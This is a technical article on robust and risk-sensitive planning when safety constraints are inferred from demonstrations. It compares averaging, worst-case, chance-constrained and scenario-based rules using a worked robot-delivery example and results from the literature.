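# Robust and risk-sensitive planning when the constraints are inferred and uncertain

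## The planning problem when constraints are inferred and uncertain

Constraint inference means working out, from people's behaviour or judgements, which limits an agent should respect. The agent may be any system that chooses a sequence of actions to earn a numerical reward, such as a robot arm or a self-driving car. Designers can write down some limits, but others are hard to state. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the distance a car should keep while merging on a highway, which can shrink in slow, dense traffic and has to grow in bad weather. Experienced drivers keep a suitable distance without a formula, so their driving is evidence about the limit.

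The evidence from which an agent infers a constraint usually fits several different limits, and the agent has to act before anyone tells it which one is right. Each candidate limit is a hypothesis, and the probabilities the agent assigns to the hypotheses after seeing the evidence form its Bayesian posterior. The agent must then choose actions that earn a high reward and respect the true limit, which it knows only through this posterior. The proposed methods differ in how far they let an unlikely hypothesis restrict the agent.

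### Constraints and the constrained Markov decision process

The simplest constraint is a set of forbidden states (situations the agent can be in) or forbidden actions. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a general car model with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². The speed limit on a given road rules out every state above 100 km/h, and a given engine rules out every acceleration above 4 m/s².

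A cost function can represent both forbidden sets and limits on how much an agent does something. It assigns a number c(s, a) to each state s and action a, and the constraint is that the total must not exceed a cap d. For a forbidden set, the cost is 1 inside the set and 0 outside it, and the cap is 0. A cap above 0 lets the agent do a limited amount of something, such as using fuel or driving close to a kerb.

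The standard framework for planning with costs is the constrained Markov decision process, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces to Altman's work of 1999. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward r(s, a), a cost c(s, a) and the cap d. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The planner looks for the policy that solves

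maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here t is the time step, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards and costs less weight, and E is the average over all possible outcomes when the agent follows π. If there are several constraints, each has its own cost function and cap.

Keeping cost separate from reward lets the designer cap cost directly, so the planner compares rewards only among policies that stay under the cap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if the designer instead gives a collision a reward of −100, the agent may still collide when it expects to gain more than 100 elsewhere, or when the designer has misjudged the scale.

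The cap limits only the average cost, so individual runs can exceed it. With d = 1, a policy that incurs a cost of 50 in one run out of a hundred and 0 in the others meets the constraint, because its expected cost is 0.5. Liu and colleagues call such a constraint soft. Lowering the cap to the smallest attainable cost, usually 0, makes the constraint hard, because costs cannot be negative and an average of 0 therefore requires every run to have zero cost. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) state the hard version directly in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, requiring the agent to satisfy the constraint at every time step with probability one.

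A change of variables makes the problem easier to solve. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state and action:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Over an infinite horizon, expected cost equals the sum of ρ(s, a) c(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ, and expected reward has the same form. Both are linear in ρ, although neither is linear in the policy. A planner can therefore solve a problem of moderate size by linear programming, which is standard and reliable. Because of the same linearity, one way of handling an uncertain constraint takes very little computation.

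### Why demonstrations yield a posterior

Suppose a robot watches a person cross a room. The person swings out to the left, passes close to something the robot cannot detect, and returns to the straight line. A straight walk would have been shorter, so something must have blocked it. The robot can infer where the obstacle's left edge lies from the closest part of the path, but it cannot infer the right edge, because an obstacle two metres wide and one that reaches the right-hand wall would both produce this walk. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, give a similar example with a box-shaped obstacle. One demonstration and two states that the robot knows to be safe determine some sides of the box but leave its upper bounds unknown in both dimensions, so the number of boxes that fit can be infinite.

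Bayes' rule turns this leftover ambiguity into probabilities. The agent starts with a prior over constraints and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of the demonstrations under each constraint. Chou and colleagues use a likelihood that is the same constant for every constraint under which the demonstrated path is locally optimal, and zero for all others. A path is locally optimal if no small change would improve it without violating a constraint. The update removes the constraints that do not fit and rescales the rest, so the short obstacle and the long one keep the relative probability they had before the walk.

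A graded likelihood allows for demonstrators who are only roughly optimal. Scobee and Sastry assume that a person takes path ξ with probability e^R(ξ) / Z(C), where R(ξ) is the path's reward and Z(C) is the sum of e^R over every path that constraint C allows. Suppose there are two paths, with rewards 2 and 1, and a person takes the lower-reward path. If both paths are allowed, that choice has probability e / (e² + e), or about 0.27. If a constraint forbids the higher-reward path, the choice has probability 1. One demonstration therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the constraint by about 3.7, and three such demonstrations multiply them by about 51. A constraint on a corner of the room that no rewarding path crosses hardly changes Z(C), so its probability stays close to the prior however many demonstrations are observed.

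Scobee and Sastry used the likelihood to select one best constraint. Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar, in *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, kept the whole probability distribution over possible constraints, and their method also accepts partial or suboptimal demonstrations. Evidence can also come from rankings. In Papadimitriou and Brown's *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024), a person sorts examples of behaviour into ranked groups and states roughly how much worse one group is than the next. In one of their simulated tasks, entering one zone carries a penalty of 10 and entering another a penalty of 100, so two hypotheses can differ in how bad a violation is as well as where it happens.

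Later work has extended constraint inference to harder systems. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) draws several plausible constraints from a posterior and tests the approach on a simulated quadcopter and a real robot arm. Zhang and colleagues learn a constraint for systems with unknown dynamics, using only safe demonstrations. Their method generates nearby behaviour that would have achieved a higher reward, and treats the demonstrator's failure to choose it as a sign that it violates a constraint. However, the method outputs a single neural network, so it gives a planner no measure of the remaining uncertainty. Single estimates also tend to understate the constraint, because many methods, as Liu and colleagues describe, prefer the smallest one that explains the behaviour. A planner that relies on such an estimate will treat the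 unseen side of an obstacle as free space.

### Two kinds of uncertainty about cost

A robot can break a limit because a wheel slips or because it was wrong about the limit. The slip reflects aleatoric uncertainty, which is chance in the environment that remains even when the agent knows the constraint exactly. The mistake about the limit reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, find that both affect constraint inference. Random dynamics push an agent into violations, and a limited set of demonstrations leads to wrong cost estimates in situations the demonstrations did not cover.

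The notation keeps the two apart. Let c_h be the cost function under hypothesis h, and let

C_h(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c_h(sₜ, aₜ) ]

be the expected cost of policy π if h is true. The expectation averages over slips and other chance events, so for a fixed hypothesis C_h(π) is a single number. The agent does not know which hypothesis holds, and the posterior therefore makes C_h(π) a random variable, which takes the value belonging to h with probability p(h). Adding up p(h) over the hypotheses for which C_h(π) exceeds d gives the probability that the policy breaks the true limit.

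This definition leaves out some aleatoric risk by design. A policy that always incurs a cost of 4 has the same C_h(π) as one that incurs 40 in a tenth of its runs and 0 in the rest. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises the standard framework because an average treats rare catastrophic costs like any others. A planner can be cautious about both the randomness of the environment and its own uncertainty about the constraints. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) sets out a nested form, with an inner measure of performance for the randomness of the environment and an outer risk measure over the posterior. The agent in that paper is unsure how its environment behaves, but the same nesting works when the constraints are uncertain.

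The distinction matters because the two kinds of risk respond differently to evidence. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) contrasts risk measured over a posterior, which shrinks as data accumulate, with the tail of the cost distribution, which remains even when the dynamics are known exactly.

How much the posterior contracts depends on what kind of data arrives. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case in which every training example comes from one place, but the unknown quantity affects outcomes only in another. More data from the first place would not reduce the uncertainty, while one observation from the second would remove it. Much the same is true of the person walking round the obstacle, since more walks along the left edge would not reduce uncertainty about the right edge,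 which a single walk there would settle. Qiu and colleagues apply this idea by choosing start and goal points for new demonstrations so that the next path is likely to touch the boundary where the posterior is least certain.

The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" remain usable for the planning problem, although some researchers would drop them. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that they have come to cover too many different things, and that researchers should derive measures of uncertainty from a particular decision and its losses. This objection has little force here because the hypothesis h and the chance events within C_h(π) have separate definitions, and the cap d already ties both to a decision.

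### A running example

A robot has to deliver a part and must choose once, without randomising, among three routes (Short, Medium and Long) and a fourth option, Wait. The cap on cost is 1. The robot's posterior contains four hypotheses, A to D, and the table gives C_h(π) for each option under each hypothesis.

| Option | Reward | Cost under A (probability 0.80) | Cost under B (0.15) | Cost under C (0.04) | Cost under D (0.01) | Mean cost | Probability of exceeding the cap |
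|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Medium | 8 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Long | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot has to make one choice without knowing which of the four cases holds. If it knew, it would take Short under A, Medium under B and Long under C, and it would Wait under D. Averaged over the posterior, it would then earn 0.80 × 10 + 0.15 × 8 + 0.04 × 5 = 9.4 and never exceed the cap.

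Medium is less likely than Short to break the limit, but breaks it by far more when it does. Wait is what Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, calls a "safe" action, a default that has a predictable outcome in every state that fits the evidence but may not perform best.

### The risk-neutral rule

The most direct way to plan with a posterior is to average over it. The risk-neutral rule maximises expected reward subject to

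Σₕ p(h) C_h(π) ≤ d

Constraining the average of C_h(π) over hypotheses is no harder than planning with a known constraint, because C_h(π) is linear in the cost function. The occupancy measure depends only on the policy and the environment, so it is the same under every hypothesis about the cost. The planner can therefore average the cost functions state by state and use the mean in an ordinary constrained Markov decision process. It needs nothing else from the posterior, except the mean cap if the hypotheses also disagree about the cap.

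In the example, the mean cost of Short is 0.20 × 4 = 0.80, that of Medium is 0.05 × 12 = 0.60, and that of Long is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. All four options are below the cap of 1, so the robot takes the one with the highest reward, Short. With probability 0.20, the true cost of Short is 4, which is four times the cap. Planning with only the most probable hypothesis, A, also selects Short, because every option has zero cost under A.

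The rule is easy to apply, since it needs one pass of a standard solver and no extra parameter for caution. It also takes severity into account. If Short cost 6 instead of 4 under B, C and D, its mean would rise to 1.2 and the robot would switch to Medium. Controlling the average is also appropriate when the stakes are small and numerous. Suppose a company sends robots into 1,000 unrelated buildings, each with its own unknown constraint and this same posterior. If the posterior is accurate, about 200 of the robots will incur a cost of 4 and the others none, for an average of 0.8. If the cost represents something like wear or cleaning bills, which the company pays from one budget, capping the average is enough.

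Repeating the trip in a single building does not have this effect. A robot that makes the trip 1,000 times faces the same unknown constraint each time, so its total cost is either 0 or 4,000, assuming no discounting and no learning along the way. Chance events such as wheel slips average out over many trips, but a mistaken belief about the constraint affects every trip. The mean of 0.8 is not the cost of Short under any hypothesis, and a mean below the cap gives little assurance if the cap marks something that must not happen even once.

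The average is also only as reliable as the probabilities behind it. Simeone shows that an agent with a fixed predictor can do no better than maximise average utility under it, provided that the predictor is calibrated. For the robot, calibration would mean that B is true in 15 per cent of the cases in which it arrives at this posterior, and that the other hypotheses also hold as often as their probabilities indicate. Posteriors from neural networks may not be calibrated. Disagreement among separately trained networks is a common proxy for epistemic uncertainty, but Young proves that this disagreement can shrink to zero while the real uncertainty stays the same. The mean cost from such an ensemble could therefore look low merely because the networks had all learned to make the same guess.

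Other rules limit a different feature of C_h(π), such as the probability that it exceeds the cap (a chance constraint) or its average in the worst part of the posterior (conditional value-at-risk). Applying them leads to different choices from the same table.

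## Satisfying every plausible constraint

The most cautious way to act on a posterior is to choose a plan that respects the limit whichever hypothesis turns out to be true. The planner first picks a credible set H, a group of hypotheses that together hold a chosen share of the posterior, such as 99 per cent. It then solves

maximise expected reward subject to C_h(π) ≤ d for every h in H

The probabilities only determine which hypotheses enter H. In the delivery example, the planner compares each option's highest cost over H with the cap of 1. If H contains all four hypotheses, the highest cost is 4 for Short, 12 for Medium, 2 for Long and 0 for Wait, so the robot waits and earns nothing. If H contains only A, B and C, which together hold 99 per cent of the posterior, Long's highest cost is 0, and the robot takes it for a reward of 5.

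### Forbidden regions

When each hypothesis is a set of forbidden states, a policy that satisfies them all must stay in the states that none of them forbids. These states are the intersection of the hypotheses' safe sets. In the example of the person who swung left around an unseen obstacle, one hypothesis is that the obstacle reaches the right-hand wall, so the intersection excludes everything from the obstacle's left edge to that wall.

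In *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) planned robot motions inside this intersection. To test a state, their method searches for a constraint that would make the state unsafe and the demonstrations locally optimal. If no such constraint exists, the state is safe under every constraint that fits the demonstrations, including the true one.

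That argument uses no probabilities, which is a large part of the rule's appeal. If the robot gives A a probability of 0.8 when 0.5 would be right, the risk-neutral rule can go wrong, but the worst-case rule produces the same plan either way, as long as H contains the same hypotheses. The worst-case rule needs the true constraint to be in H, and it may not be. The proof assumes that the planner knows the general form of the constraint, such as a box, and that the demonstrations are locally optimal. Chou and colleagues could not prove the guarantee for demonstrations that are only roughly optimal, although the safe sets they recovered still tended to be conservative.

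The other argument for the rule is that some harm cannot be undone. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) argue in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* that a self-driving car must avoid collisions outright, not just be penalized for them. The argument extends to uncertain constraints, because a planner that averages over hypotheses will allow some chance of a crash, which good driving afterwards cannot make up for.

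The rule leaves the planner more room when the planner can infer more from the demonstrations. The 2018 paper includes a grid of 25 cells, which allows 2²⁵ possible forbidden sets, or about 34 million. Four demonstrations show that 17 of the cells are safe, which leaves 256 possible sets. From this alone, a worst-case planner would have to stay on those 17 cells. But the demonstrators were also taking the shortest permitted path, so any shorter path must cross a forbidden cell. This cuts the 256 sets to three, which differ only in whether they include two particular cells. A worst-case planner must still avoid both cells, and no further demonstration of this kind could tell the three sets apart.

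That paper's guarantee is that, under stated conditions, every state the method marks as forbidden really is forbidden. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) extended this kind of guarantee to robot arms and quadrotors. Avoiding the states that are certainly forbidden does not make a plan safe, because others may be forbidden too. A planner needs a guarantee about which states are safe, and the 2020 method supplied one. In one test, a seven-jointed arm had to serve drinks without spilling them, hitting the bar or crowding the customer. Five human demonstrations in virtual reality were enough to determine all 15 unknown parameters of the constraint. The recovered safe set matched the true one, so in this case satisfying every plausible constraint does not reduce the achievable reward.

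### A linear program for several cost functions

If the cap is above 0, a policy may visit costly states in moderation, and intersecting safe sets of states no longer describes the problem. Suppose that H contains N cost functions, c₁ to c_N. The planner can again work with the occupancy measure ρ(s, a) and choose non-negative values that

maximise Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σₐ ρ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a) for every state s′

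and Σ ρ(s, a) c_h(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) d for h = 1, …, N

Sums without a subscript run over all states and actions, μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a. The equations require the frequency of being in each state to equal the frequency of starting or arriving there. Dividing ρ(s, a) by its sum over all actions in s gives the probability that the policy takes action a in s.

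Every expression is linear in ρ, so this is a linear program, and each hypothesis adds one inequality. It is also an ordinary constrained Markov decision process with N cost limits, a form that Liu and colleagues treat as standard, so existing solvers apply unchanged. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) derives the corresponding linear program for an agent that is unsure of its reward and wants the highest guaranteed return. It also covers infinite sets of reward functions, where the problem is still a linear program if the set is a polytope, a region with flat sides and finitely many corners. The same holds for costs, because a linear function over a polytope is highest at a corner, so a policy that meets the cap at every corner meets it throughout the set.

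The solution may randomise. If the delivery robot could choose Long or Wait with equal probability, its expected cost under D would be 1, which meets the cap, and its expected reward would be 2.5 instead of 0. The running example excludes randomising because the robot would still take Long half the time, at a cost of 2 if D is true.

Grand-Clément shows that the best policy can also depend on where the agent starts, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has one policy that is best from every state. The program assumes that the agent does not observe rewards or costs as it acts. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives nothing, but the agent does not know which is which. Without feedback, it can guarantee only an average of 0.5 per step, by choosing at random. With feedback, the agent can identify the better action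 after one try, which raises the guaranteed return from 5 to 9.5 at a discount factor of 0.9.

### Taking the worst case in each state separately

A planner can replace N constraints with a single cost function that gives each state-action pair its highest cost under any hypothesis. This is simple, but it can combine costs from hypotheses that cannot all be true.

Suppose a robot must cross room X and then room Y, and the cap is 1. One of the rooms has a delicate floor, and crossing it counts 1 toward the cap. Under the first hypothesis the delicate floor is in X, and under the second it is in Y. The trip totals 1 under either hypothesis, so it satisfies the worst-case rule. A planner that takes the maximum for each room separately gets 1 for X and 1 for Y. It rejects the trip because these add up to 2, even though the evidence shows that only one floor is delicate.

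An uncertainty set is rectangular if the unknown values in one state can vary independently of those in the others, and joint, or coupled, if it links values across states. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) traces the assumption of rectangularity to its use in dynamic programming, which solves a problem one state at a time. It looks for the worst case in each state separately, so it gives the right answer if the worst cases can all occur together. *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) proves that otherwise the method solves the problem for the smallest rectangular set that contains the joint one. In the example, this larger set includes the case with two delicate floors.

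Researchers have had good reason to accept this extra caution when the environment's dynamics are uncertain. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018) recount in *Robust Markov Decision Process* that finding the best policy for a general set of transition probabilities is strongly NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. That reason does not apply when only the costs are uncertain, because the linear program handles joint sets directly.

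The difference can affect performance as well as caution. Gadot and colleagues trained policies against rectangular and joint sets of reward functions, then tested them on 1,000 rewards drawn from a distribution in which errors in different states were correlated. The policies trained on joint sets did better on average in the worst 5 per cent of cases, and were less sensitive to a poor choice of set size. But the two approaches agree on strictly forbidden states, because a cap of 0 means a policy must avoid every state that has a positive cost under any hypothesis, whether the planner checks the hypotheses one by one or takes the maximum first.

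### Mixtures of safe demonstrations

A planner can sometimes apply the worst-case rule without listing any hypotheses. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) considers several demonstrators who have different, unknown goals but obey the same constraints. Each constraint limits a weighted sum of known features of behaviour, such as speed or distance from other cars, but the weights are unknown.

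Suppose that policies π₁ and π₂ are both safe, and that a new policy follows π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise. Under any cost function c for which both demonstrations meet the cap, the expected cost of the mixture is

λ C(π₁) + (1 − λ) C(π₂) ≤ λd + (1 − λ)d = d

The mixture is therefore safe under every constraint that the demonstrations satisfy, including the true one. Any policy with the same expected features as a mixture is also safe under these constraints, even if it behaves quite differently from moment to moment. The method, CoCoRL, searches among all such policies for the one that best serves a new goal.

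Lindner and colleagues also prove that this set cannot safely be any larger, because every policy outside it violates some constraint that fits all the demonstrations. This makes the method very cautious. If speed is the only feature and two drivers average 40 and 50 km/h, the method permits averages between 40 and 50 but not an average of 30, because the demonstrations do not rule out a minimum speed.

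The experiments compared CoCoRL with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour and so treats the constraint as a penalty. In 10 × 10 grids with limits on visits to certain cells, CoCoRL always returned safe policies, which approached the best safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew. All three versions of inverse reinforcement learning produced policies that broke the limits, including one that knew the demonstrators' true rewards. An idealised imitator that reused the best demonstrated policy did as well as CoCoRL when the grid's dynamics stayed the same, but became unsafe when they changed.

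In a simulated road junction, CoCoRL learned from cars turning left and right and then had to drive straight on. Every policy it found within its safe set was safe. With few demonstrations, the optimiser sometimes found no policy in that set, and the car stood still before the junction as a fallback. CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to reach high returns. Qiu and colleagues (2025) chose demonstrations that test the uncertain boundaries, which is one way to learn more from each. The safety guarantee also requires every demonstration to be safe, since a single unsafe one would enlarge the set of permitted policies.

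### How one improbable hypothesis can decide the plan

Hypothesis D has a probability of only 0.01, yet including it changes the robot's choice from Long to Wait. The result would be the same if its probability were one in a million, or if Long cost 1.1 under D instead of 2. This is the main objection to the rule, and it becomes stronger as hypotheses are added, since each one can only remove options.

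In 2020, Chou and colleagues allowed for the possibility that a demonstrator wanted to make the path longer instead of shorter. The demonstrations could then be explained without any obstacle, and the method could not certify any state as safe or unsafe. A much richer family of goals, with 20 parameters instead of 2, did not cause this problem because every goal in it penalised length. Later that year, the same researchers gave up guaranteed safety for most realistic settings, arguing that the intersection of safe sets can be tiny or disconnected. A robot arm in a cluttered home, for example, would need demonstrations that touched every one of the many constraints around it.

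Defenders of the rule can reply that the credible level controls this effect. The planner can leave out the least probable hypotheses, and the choice then changes step by step:

| Hypotheses in H | Share of the posterior | Choice | Reward | Probability of exceeding the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 100% | Wait | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 99% | Long | 5 | 0.01 |
| A, B | 95% | Medium | 8 | 0.05 |
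| A | 80% | Short | 10 | 0.20 |

If the posterior is accurate, the probability of breaking the true limit is at most the posterior probability outside H. With this reply, the rule loses part of its original appeal, because the planner must now rely on the total probability of H, though still not on how that probability is divided among its members.

However, a credible level does not determine which hypotheses to include. Three sets in the example hold at least 95 per cent of the posterior without covering all of it. With A and B, the robot takes Medium. With A, B and C, it takes Long. With A, B and D, which hold 96 per cent, it can only wait. Adding hypotheses in order of probability would select the first set, but this convention fails when there are ties. If C and D each had a probability of 0.025, the planner could reach 97.5 per cent by adding either one to A and B, and the robot would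 take Long if the planner added C but Wait if it added D. For a continuous quantity, such as the size of a square obstacle, the most probable region can depend on whether the planner describes the square by its side or its area.

The planner could instead use whichever set of hypotheses with sufficient probability permits the option with the highest reward. An option then qualifies whenever the hypotheses under which it breaks the limit have a small enough total probability. The planner therefore no longer needs a credible set and can limit the probability of violation directly.

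## Limiting the probability of violating the true constraint

A chance constraint lets a plan break the limit under some hypotheses, provided that their total probability is small. The planner solves

maximise expected reward subject to Pr_h( C_h(π) ≤ d ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here Pr_h is probability under the posterior, and the designer sets the risk level δ.

In the delivery example at δ = 0.10, the rule excludes Short because it exceeds the cap with probability 0.20, so the robot takes Medium for a reward of 8. Lowering δ makes the robot choose Long and then Wait, as adding hypotheses to the credible set did.

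Planning under the chance constraint amounts to worst-case planning over a set of hypotheses that the planner chooses to suit its plan. A policy meets the constraint if and only if it stays within the cap under every hypothesis in some set that holds at least 1 − δ of the posterior probability.

This removes the problem with ties. If C and D again each have probability 0.025, and δ is 0.025, the robot can leave out D. It can then take Long, because D is the only hypothesis under which Long breaks the limit.

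Equivalently, the (1 − δ) quantile of C_h(π), known in finance and operations research as its value-at-risk, must be at most d. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, minimise this quantile for a relief agency that must stock food and medicine without knowing its true costs or demand. The minimum is the smallest budget that covers the agency's expected costs with the chosen probability.

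### Choosing the hypotheses before the plan

In *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, Shah, Li and Shah (2019) describe a robot that infers the rules for a task from demonstrations. Each hypothesis is a formula in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never enter this corner" or "do not place the bowl until the plate is down". Under the criterion they call "chance constrained", the planner fixes a set of formulas in advance, adding the most probable ones until their total probability reaches 1 − δ and discarding the rest. It is then rewarded for each formula in the set that it satisfies, weighted by that formula's probability.

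In one of their examples, three formulas with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 each require a visit to a different corner. At δ = 0.3 the planner discards the third. A true chance constraint would lead to the same choice, since no other pair of formulas has a total probability of at least 0.7. But at δ = 0.4 any two of the three would be enough, and a planner free to choose could skip whichever corner was hardest to reach. A planner that discards formulas in the fixed order would still drop the one with probability 0.25.

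Shah and colleagues compare this rule with three others: satisfy only the most probable formula, satisfy as many formulas as possible, and maximise a score they call minimum regret. This score adds p(h) for each formula the robot satisfies and subtracts p(h) for each one it breaks. If the robot satisfies formulas with total probability q, its score is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. Maximising the score is therefore the same as minimising the probability of breaking the true rules.

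They tested three of the rules on setting a dinner table with eight objects, three of which had to be placed in a particular order. After 30 demonstrations, the belief contained 25 formulas, and the true one was only the fourth most probable. Each trained policy then set the table 20,000 times in simulation.

| Rule | Formulas used | Runs that broke the true rules | Different placement orders |
|---|---|---|---|
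| Minimum regret | 25 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most probable formula lacked one of the true ordering rules, and a policy trained on it alone failed about half the time. Adding two more formulas to the training nearly eliminated the failures, even though none of the three was the true formula, so the added formulas must have supplied the missing rule. Planning with a posterior can therefore produce safe behaviour even when the true formula is not ranked near the top. The more cautious policies also used fewer of the 6,720 valid orders. Discarding formulas helped mainly by reducing computation, because it shrank the model of the rules from 3,025 states to 353.

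### Why the exact problem is hard

Under a chance constraint, a random mixture of two acceptable policies can be unacceptable, which cannot happen in worst-case planning. Suppose the cap is 1 and δ, the allowed probability of exceeding it, is 0.10. One corridor costs 4 under a hypothesis with probability 0.10, the other costs 4 under a different hypothesis with probability 0.10, and each costs 0 under all other hypotheses. Either corridor alone meets the chance constraint. Choosing between them by coin toss has an expected cost of 2 under each of the two hypotheses, so it exceeds the cap with probability 0.20. The set of acceptable policies is therefore not convex, and a solver that improves a plan by small steps can get stuck at one that is far from the best.

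With finitely many hypotheses, the planner can add a yes-or-no variable y_h for each one to the linear program over occupancy measures:

Σ ρ(s, a) c_h(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) d + M y_h for every h

Σₕ p(h) y_h ≤ δ, with each y_h equal to 0 or 1

M is a number large enough that the first inequality holds for any plan when y_h = 1. Setting y_h to 1 therefore allows the plan to violate the constraint under hypothesis h, and the second line limits the total probability of the hypotheses for which this is allowed. This is a mixed-integer program, the form that Meraklı and Küçükyavuz also use. Solvers handle many such programs well, but 30 hypotheses allow about a billion combinations of the y_h, and the running time of every known method grows exponentially with the number of hypotheses in the worst case.

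Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, showed that some versions of the problem are efficiently solvable and others "highly intractable". As Meraklı and Küçükyavuz report, one of the easy cases is a Gaussian distribution over rewards. The same argument works for costs. If the vector of costs is Gaussian with mean c̄ and covariance matrix V, the total cost of any policy is Gaussian too, and for δ below one half the chance constraint becomes

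c̄ᵀρ + z √(ρᵀVρ) ≤ (1 − γ) d

where z is 1.28 for δ = 0.10 and 2.33 for δ = 0.01. The planner adds a margin to the mean cost in proportion to its standard deviation. This constraint is convex, and standard solvers handle it quickly. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) derives a version for uncertain rewards that assumes only a known mean and covariance. It replaces z with √((1 − δ)/δ), which is 3 at δ = 0.10, so dropping the Gaussian assumption more than doubles the margin.

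A posterior over obstacles or rules is rarely close to Gaussian, and treating it as Gaussian can lead a planner to reject plans that satisfy the probability limit δ or accept plans that violate it. Medium has a mean cost of 0.60 and a standard deviation of about 2.6. At δ = 0.10, the Gaussian formula gives 0.60 + 1.28 × 2.6, or about 3.9, and rejects Medium, although it exceeds the cap with probability only 0.05. At δ = 0.005, the formula gives 0.02 + 2.58 × 0.2, or about 0.54, for Long and accepts it, although it exceeds the cap with probability 0.01.

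Convexity can also be lost when there are several limits, or one limit that applies at many points along a path. The designer can give each limit its own risk level, or impose a joint chance constraint, which requires all of them to hold at once with probability 1 − δ. *Joint chance-constrained programs and the intersection of mixing sets* (2019) notes that joint constraints produce a non-convex problem even if each restriction is convex. *Distributionally Robust Complex Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2026) addresses the same difficulty by replacing the joint constraint with convex approximations.

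### Planning against sampled constraints

The scenario approach, which Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The scenario approach to robust control design*, applied to control problems, avoids calculating the probability of violation. The planner draws N hypotheses independently from the posterior and finds the best plan that satisfies all of them. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give a sufficient number of draws for convex problems:

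N ≥ (2/δ) (ln(1/β) + n)

Here n is the number of variables the planner optimises, and β is the accepted probability of an unlucky set of draws. With probability at least 1 − β, the hypotheses that the resulting plan violates have a total posterior probability of at most δ. The formula does not depend on the number of hypotheses, so it works even when there are infinitely many, as long as the planner can sample from the posterior.

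Campi and colleagues use it to design a noise-cancelling controller with three variables. For δ = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, the formula gives 200 × (23.03 + 3), which they round up to 5,206 draws. N grows slowly with the required confidence, since lowering β to 10⁻²⁰ does not quite double it. It grows faster with the number of variables, reaching about 205,000 with 1,000 variables instead of three.

A plan that satisfies every draw can be much more cautious than the chance constraint requires. Suppose the delivery robot may randomise among its four options, which leaves three free probabilities to choose. For δ = 0.10 and β = 10⁻⁶, the formula requires 337 draws. Hypothesis D has a probability of only 0.01, but it appears at least once in about 97 per cent of such samples, and C is almost certain to appear. When both appear, the best plan that satisfies every draw has an expected reward of 2.5.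 Under the exact chance constraint, the robot could ignore C and D, take Short a quarter of the time and Medium otherwise, and earn an expected 8.5. The robot loses most of its reward because random draws include hypotheses regardless of how much reward it must give up to satisfy them. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* describes a method that uses fewer draws per attempt but may have to repeat the process.

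The formula does not cover most motion planning around obstacles, which is usually non-convex because a path can pass on either side of an obstacle. Grammatico, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *A Scenario Approach for Non-Convex Control Design*, extended the scenario approach to a wide class of non-convex problems. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) instead assess the guarantee after finding the solution, based on how many of the sampled constraints were needed to determine it. If a few of the samples would have produced the same plan on their own, the rest are evidence that the plan also satisfies constraint hypotheses the planner never sampled.

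### Choosing which obstacles to plan for

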